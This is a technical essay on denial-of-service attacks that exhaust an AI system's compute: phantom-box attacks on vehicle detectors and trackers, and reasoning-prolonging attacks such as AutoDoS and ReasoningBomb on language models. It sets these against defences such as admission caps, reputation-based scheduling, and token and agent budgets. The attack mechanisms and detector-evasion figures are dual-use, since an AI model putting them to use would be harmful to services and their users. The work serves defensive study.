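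4. It removes any box that overlaps too much with a more confident one.

Two boxes of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels cover 120 in total, so their overlap is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.45, NMS would keep only the more confident one.

A tracker then links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that the system can tell whether a pedestrian is the same one as before. It keeps a pool of tracks, one for each object. In every frame, it predicts where each object should be and matches the predictions to the new boxes. An unmatched box can start a new track, while an unmatched track stays in the pool for a set time, such as 30 frames, in case the object is only hidden. With $M$ tracks and $N$ boxes, the tracker may have to compare $M \times N$ pairs.

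### Phantom boxes

In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) overloaded NMS with one pattern of pixel changes that an attacker can add to many different images. The pattern makes the detector propose "phantom" boxes where there are no objects. The detector still finds the real objects, so the attack can go unnoticed for longer.

The Overload attack also floods NMS with boxes. On an Nvidia NX, a small embedded computer, it made a single image take up to ten times as long to process. NMS normally takes a negligible share of processing time on a high-end GPU, so the attack is more dangerous on small devices.

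An attacker who wants to preserve the real detections has to accept a smaller slowdown. Gu and colleagues report in their survey that the version of Groundswell mentioned earlier, which slowed a detector 2.7-fold, preserved only 18% of the original detections. A milder version preserved 64% and slowed the detector about 1.6-fold, to 24.0 milliseconds per image, which is within the 30-millisecond limit that Groundswell's developers adopted.

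SlowTrack extends the overload to the tracker. Its phantom boxes start new tracks, and later ones renew those tracks before they expire. An emission cap on the detector doesn't prevent this. If the detector passes on at most 500 boxes per frame, each box starts or renews a track, and tracks last 30 frames unless renewed, the pool can grow towards 15,000 tracks. The tracker would then compare up to 7.5 million box-track pairs per frame. In a driving simulator, SlowTrack reportedly caused crashes about 95% of the time, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks.

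Some newer detectors don't need NMS, but their trackers can still be overloaded. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacked such systems, and Gu and colleagues report that the detector's own running time stayed within 1% of normal. When pixels changed by at most 8 on the 255-point scale, the whole system using one common tracker took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long but missed no 33-millisecond deadlines. Changes of up to 32 made one system take 13.5 times as long and miss every deadline.

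### What a cap of ten detections does

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) developed EVADE, a framework for testing whether attacks on NMS would work in realistic conditions. They tested four published attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, on 15 versions of the YOLO detector. Attack images made for one YOLO version or size didn't work on others, so an attacker would have to know the exact model. The universal patterns also failed when applied to a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road scenes.

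Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that NMS latency attacks in their current form are "just fantasy". They base their conclusion about hardware on timing NMS with artificial sets of boxes, rather than timing every attack on every platform. On a GPU, the models couldn't produce enough boxes to push NMS past limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a CPU, YOLOv5 could pass up to 25,000 boxes to NMS, enough for it to reach 2 seconds, but YOLOv8 could pass only 8,000, which kept NMS under half a second.

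These maximums act as admission caps. In the worst case, 25,000 boxes require about 312 million comparisons and 8,000 require about 32 million.

EVADE also tested an emission cap, which limits how many boxes the detector software returns per image. Lowering the cap from its usual limit of 300 to 10 cut the output under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8, close to the 5 boxes for clean images. But the cap holds the output to at most 10 boxes however much work NMS does, so the drop doesn't show that NMS did less work.

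The software runs the candidate boxes through NMS before discarding the surplus. If an attack sends 8,000 boxes to NMS and 280 survive, the software compares the same pairs whether it then returns all 280 or only 10. Returning fewer boxes therefore doesn't show that NMS did less work.

NMS goes through the boxes from most to least confident, so a different implementation could use the emission cap to limit NMS's own work by stopping once it has kept ten. After sorting, that would take at most about 80,000 comparisons for 8,000 boxes, instead of 32 million. Gu and colleagues note that the tested software computes the full result before applying the cap. They also found no study that measured NMS time under attack while varying the number of boxes admitted.

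The cap of ten reduces the number of boxes the tracker receives in each frame, but Monteuuis and colleagues chose it to match the largest number of objects in any test image. On a street with 25 visible pedestrians, the same cap would discard at least 15 of them.

### Caps inside the tracker

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, placed admission caps where SlowTrack causes the overload. Their tracker matches boxes to tracks in three rounds, first using confident boxes, then less confident ones, and finally tracks that it hasn't yet confirmed. TrackShield limits both the tracks and the boxes that enter each round. In the main test, the limits were 24 tracks and 20 boxes, then 4 and 19, then 2 and 4. The tracker could therefore compare at most

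$$24 \times 20 + 4 \times 19 + 2 \times 4 = 564$$

pairs per frame, however many phantom boxes the detector produced.

TrackShield also monitors the tracker for unusual counts, such as a sudden rise in the number of tracks. When it detects an anomaly, it limits new tracks to 15 per frame. If at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, it also deletes tracks that meet two of three conditions: young age, few matches, and low confidence.

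The tests used a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles. The last column gives the share of frames that the whole pipeline, including the detector, took more than 50 milliseconds to process.

| Condition | Average tracks in pool | Tracker time (ms) | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 | 100% |
| Attack, monitoring measures only | 365.0 | 44.18 | 100% |
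| Attack, admission caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 | 79.6% |
| Attack, all measures | 1.8 | 6.27 | 0.7% |

The admission caps alone made the tracker 11 times as fast under attack, but the system still missed most of its deadlines. The detector used most of the 50 milliseconds, so a few extra milliseconds in the tracker caused a miss. The pool also kept growing, because the software excluded surplus tracks from matching but still stored them and predicted their positions. A longer attack would probably have increased the 12.62-millisecond average.

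The defence keeps the system on time, but the system then finds far fewer real objects. In a separate test with 12,075 real object positions, the undefended tracker found 3,812 of them under attack, along with 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield, it found 28 real positions and 36 false ones. Gu and colleagues argue that timely output, even if degraded, gives other parts of the vehicle a chance to respond. Those parts would need a warning of the attack, because an almost empty list of objects could also mean an empty road. The admission caps took effect on every attacked frame, which could help trigger that warning.

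Without an attack, TrackShield's default setting slightly lowered a standard tracking score, which subtracts missed objects, false objects and identity errors, from 57.6% to 56.5%. At the most sensitive setting, TrackShield deleted nearly every new track and the score fell to 17.4%. The researchers set the caps using clean frames from the same video, which favours the defence. A car that drives from a quiet road into a crowded junction would need higher caps or it would lose track of real pedestrians.

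In a second test, TrackShield protected a tracker that also compares the appearance of objects. Total tracking time under attack fell from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame, which is still far too slow for a moving vehicle. About 10.85 of the remaining seconds were spent computing the appearance of every box before the admission caps applied. A cap between the detector and the tracker would reduce this work too. *TrackFlood* tested such a cap, which brought the total time to within 3% of normal but, with one detector, kept only 42% of the boxes in clean images.

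The TrackShield tests didn't include an attacker who adapts to the defence. Such an attacker couldn't exceed the limit of 564 comparisons, but could try to avoid the monitoring measures or to attack stages that have no cap.

### Output limits in text generation

In text generation, a cap on a stage's output also limits the stage's own work. The model produces each token in a separate step, so a cap of 1,000 tokens limits it to 1,000 steps.

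An output limit has to cover everything the model generates. If it covers only the visible answer, a reasoning model could write 20,000 hidden tokens before a 300-token reply. If a service generates eight answers and returns the best one, a 1,000-token limit on the returned answer lets it generate 8,000 tokens. Long prompts need their own limit, because an output limit doesn't reduce the work of reading them.

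Developers can also encourage a model to write less. The TALE method estimates a question's difficulty and puts a token budget in the prompt. Concise CoT prompts the model to reason briefly, and shortened responses by about 48%. CoT-Valve adjusts the model's weights instead. On a set of school mathematics problems, it cut the average reasoning from 741 to 225 tokens, while accuracy fell by less than 0.2%.

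Gu and colleagues point out that none of these methods guarantees a maximum length. A model can fail to follow a request for brevity, and a malicious user may be able to remove or change the request. Training can lower the average length, but an unusual prompt can still produce a very long answer. Enforcing a fixed limit requires software that stops the model when it reaches that limit.

A hard token limit can cut off an honest answer in the middle of a calculation and make it useless, though the user may still pay for the tokens. Encouraging the model to be brief reduces this problem. If an answer would take 5,000 tokens and the limit is 4,000, shortening it by 48% brings it to 2,600, and the model can finish.

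### Scheduling and early termination in PD3F

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses each customer's past requests to decide which customers to serve first and when to start bringing an answer to an end. For each request, it records the running time, the peak GPU memory and processor use, and the lengths of the input and output. It then checks how heavy the request was and whether its pattern of resource use resembled that of honest requests.

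Every user has a reputation score. Requests that look abnormal by both measures lower it sharply, and normal requests raise it. The server gives priority to users with high scores, while those who have waited a long time gradually recover lost points. The score also determines the length at which the software starts trying to end an answer:

$$L_u = L_{\min} + \frac{S_u}{S_0}(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

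Here $S_u$ is the user's score, $S_0$ the score of a new user, $L_{\max}$ the server's output limit, and $L_{\min}$ twice the average output length. With an average of 500 tokens and a limit of 16,000, a user who has lost half of the initial score gets 8,500 tokens before early termination begins. The software then adjusts the probability of the end-of-sequence token to make the answer stop, based partly on how repetitive the text is. The model may continue for a while past $L_u$, which is a soft limit, but it cannot exceed $L_{\max}$.

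Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six open models with three kinds of attack, including AutoDoS and poisoned fine-tuning. In the AutoDoS tests, PD3F raised honest users' throughput by nearly 500% compared with serving requests in order of arrival. The gain in total throughput, which also counts the attacker's requests, ranged from 2.6-fold on Llama 8B to 1.2-fold on Qwen 72B.

In separate tests with a higher share of attacks, scheduling raised honest users' throughput by more than 80% on average. Early termination cut total processing time by about half on average and by up to 60% on Llama 70B.

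Without an attack, Llama 70B took 67% longer to process the same legitimate requests with PD3F (7,916 seconds) than in order of arrival (4,750 seconds). Four of the other five models ran somewhat faster with PD3F, and the fifth ran about 5% slower. Zhang and colleagues describe performance without an attack as comparable to ordinary scheduling, but their results for Llama 70B don't support this.

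All the tests used simulated users on local servers. On a public service, an attacker could reset their score by opening a new account. The software also can't measure a request's running time or output length until the request has run, so it would handle the first attack from each account normally.

### Limits for a training job

A training job needs several limits because poisoned data can increase its use of different resources. The table shows what each limit controls and what an honest developer loses when the job reaches it.

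| Limit | What it doesn't control | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | The time and memory each step takes | Accuracy, if the data needs more training |
| Wall-clock time | The number of GPUs in use | The remaining training, even if the machine was merely slow |
| GPU memory | How long the job runs | The whole run, if it crashes without saving |
| GPU-hours | Brief peaks in memory | The remaining training |

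The earlier job of 45,000 steps on 8 GPUs normally uses 50 GPU-hours, and the developer sets a limit of 60 GPU-hours. If hard-to-learn images raise the number of steps needed to 60,000, the job stops after 54,000. If long inputs slow each step to 0.8 seconds, it stops after 33,750 of its 45,000 steps. A limit of 50,000 steps would have let the slower job finish and use 80 GPU-hours.

Regular checkpoints, which store the model's weights and the other values needed to resume training, limit how much progress is lost in a crash. If the software saves one every 30 minutes, a crash on 8 GPUs loses at most 4 GPU-hours of work. When the job approaches a limit, the software can save a final checkpoint and stop, and the developer can then inspect the data and decide whether to continue.

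A job's GPU-hour limit should cover all attempts. If the software restarts a job five times and gives each attempt a new limit of 60 GPU-hours, the original run and the restarts can use 360 in total. Resuming from the same checkpoint also won't help if the same batch of poisoned data exhausts the memory again. A memory limit needs its own stopping rule, since limiting the number of Gaussians in 3D reconstruction didn't fully control memory use.

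Stopping a training run early may produce a less accurate model than planning a shorter run from the start. Many training schedules make smaller adjustments to the weights near the end, and a job that stops 75% of the way through never reaches that stage.

### Limits for an agent's session

An operator can limit an agent's number of calls, depth of delegation and total cost. A call limit stops endless repetition, but each call can still be expensive. A depth limit restricts the levels of delegation, but not how many agents each agent can start. If every agent can start three more, two levels of delegation allow 13 agents in total and four allow 121. The operator therefore also has to limit the number of agents at each level.

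A cost limit covers the whole session only if all its agents and tools share one budget. In the earlier example of an agent whose input grows with every call, a $1 limit would stop the agent after 16 calls if nothing were cached, at a cost of about 94 cents. A legitimate task that needed 20 calls, or $1.41, would be left unfinished, and the user would still have paid for most of the work.

Stopping an agent can also leave its work in an inconsistent state. It may have edited half the files in a software project, or placed an order without recording it. The operator can reserve part of the budget for ending the session safely. With a $1 budget, for example, the agent might start no new work after spending 90 cents and use the rest to save its progress and list what remains. The user could then approve more spending. The final steps must have their own cap, or an attack could drive up their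 cost too.

### Caps compared with detection

A cap applies to every input, whether or not it is an attack. A detector has to tell attacks from legitimate requests, and an attacker can search for inputs that it misses. ReasoningBomb, the attack that generates puzzles to prolong reasoning, evaded the detectors it was tested against between 98.4% and 99.8% of the time.

The following example assumes that a service receives 100,000 legitimate requests and 1,000 attacks that each generate 20,000 tokens. A detector catches 98% of familiar attacks and wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests. An attacker who adapts to the detector evades it 99.8% of the time. A cap of 8,000 tokens per answer cuts off the 0.5% of legitimate answers that are longer.

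| Protection | Tokens used by attacks | Honest requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 0 |
| Detector, familiar attacks | 0.4 million | 1,000 |
| Detector, attacker who adapts | 20 million | 1,000 |
| Cap of 8,000 tokens | 8 million | 500 |

The detector protects better than the cap against attacks it recognises, because it can block them before they use many tokens. The cap lets every attack use the full allowance, but it still limits token use when the attacker changes the prompt.

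A cap affects people whose legitimate requests are unusually demanding. An operator can set a fairly clear upper limit for a road camera, because only so many relevant objects fit in its view. Choosing a limit for a reasoning model is harder, because the operator can't know in advance how much work the next difficult question needs.

Operators can use both methods. In the TrackShield tests, the admission caps limited the number of comparisons, and the monitoring measures cut missed deadlines from 79.6% to 0.7%. A false alarm does less harm if the system lowers a flagged request's priority instead of refusing it.

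### When every stage stays within its cap

Caps on individual stages don't necessarily keep the whole job within its limit. Suppose a research service uses a language model in three stages, first to divide a question into smaller ones, then to write notes on each, and finally to write the answer. The operator wants to keep every request below 15,000 generated tokens.

| Stage | Honest request | Cap |
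|---|---|---|
| Plan | 200 tokens, 3 smaller questions | 1,000 tokens, 10 smaller questions |
| Notes | 400 tokens per question, 1,200 in total | 2,000 tokens per question |
| Answer | 1,500 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Total | 2,900 tokens | 29,000 tokens |

An attack that drives all three stages to their caps produces 29,000 tokens: 1,000 of planning, 20,000 of notes and 8,000 of answer. This is almost twice the intended maximum, although no stage has exceeded its own cap. An attack on a single stage produces a much smaller total for the request: 6,500 tokens if only planning reaches its cap, 7,700 if only the notes do, and 9,400 if only the answer does. An operator who tests each stage separately would therefore wrongly conclude that the caps are low enough.

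The operator could lower the caps to five smaller questions, with 1,200 tokens of notes on each. With 1,000 tokens for the plan and 8,000 for the answer, the maximum would then be 15,000. But a legitimate request with six smaller questions would lose one of them, even if it needed only 5,000 tokens in total.

A shared budget would let that request finish. Every stage would draw on the same 15,000 tokens, and the software would reserve 4,000 for the answer. Under attack, the plan would use 1,000 tokens, leaving 10,000 for notes on five smaller questions at 2,000 tokens each. The software would then skip the other five questions and write an answer from the notes it had.
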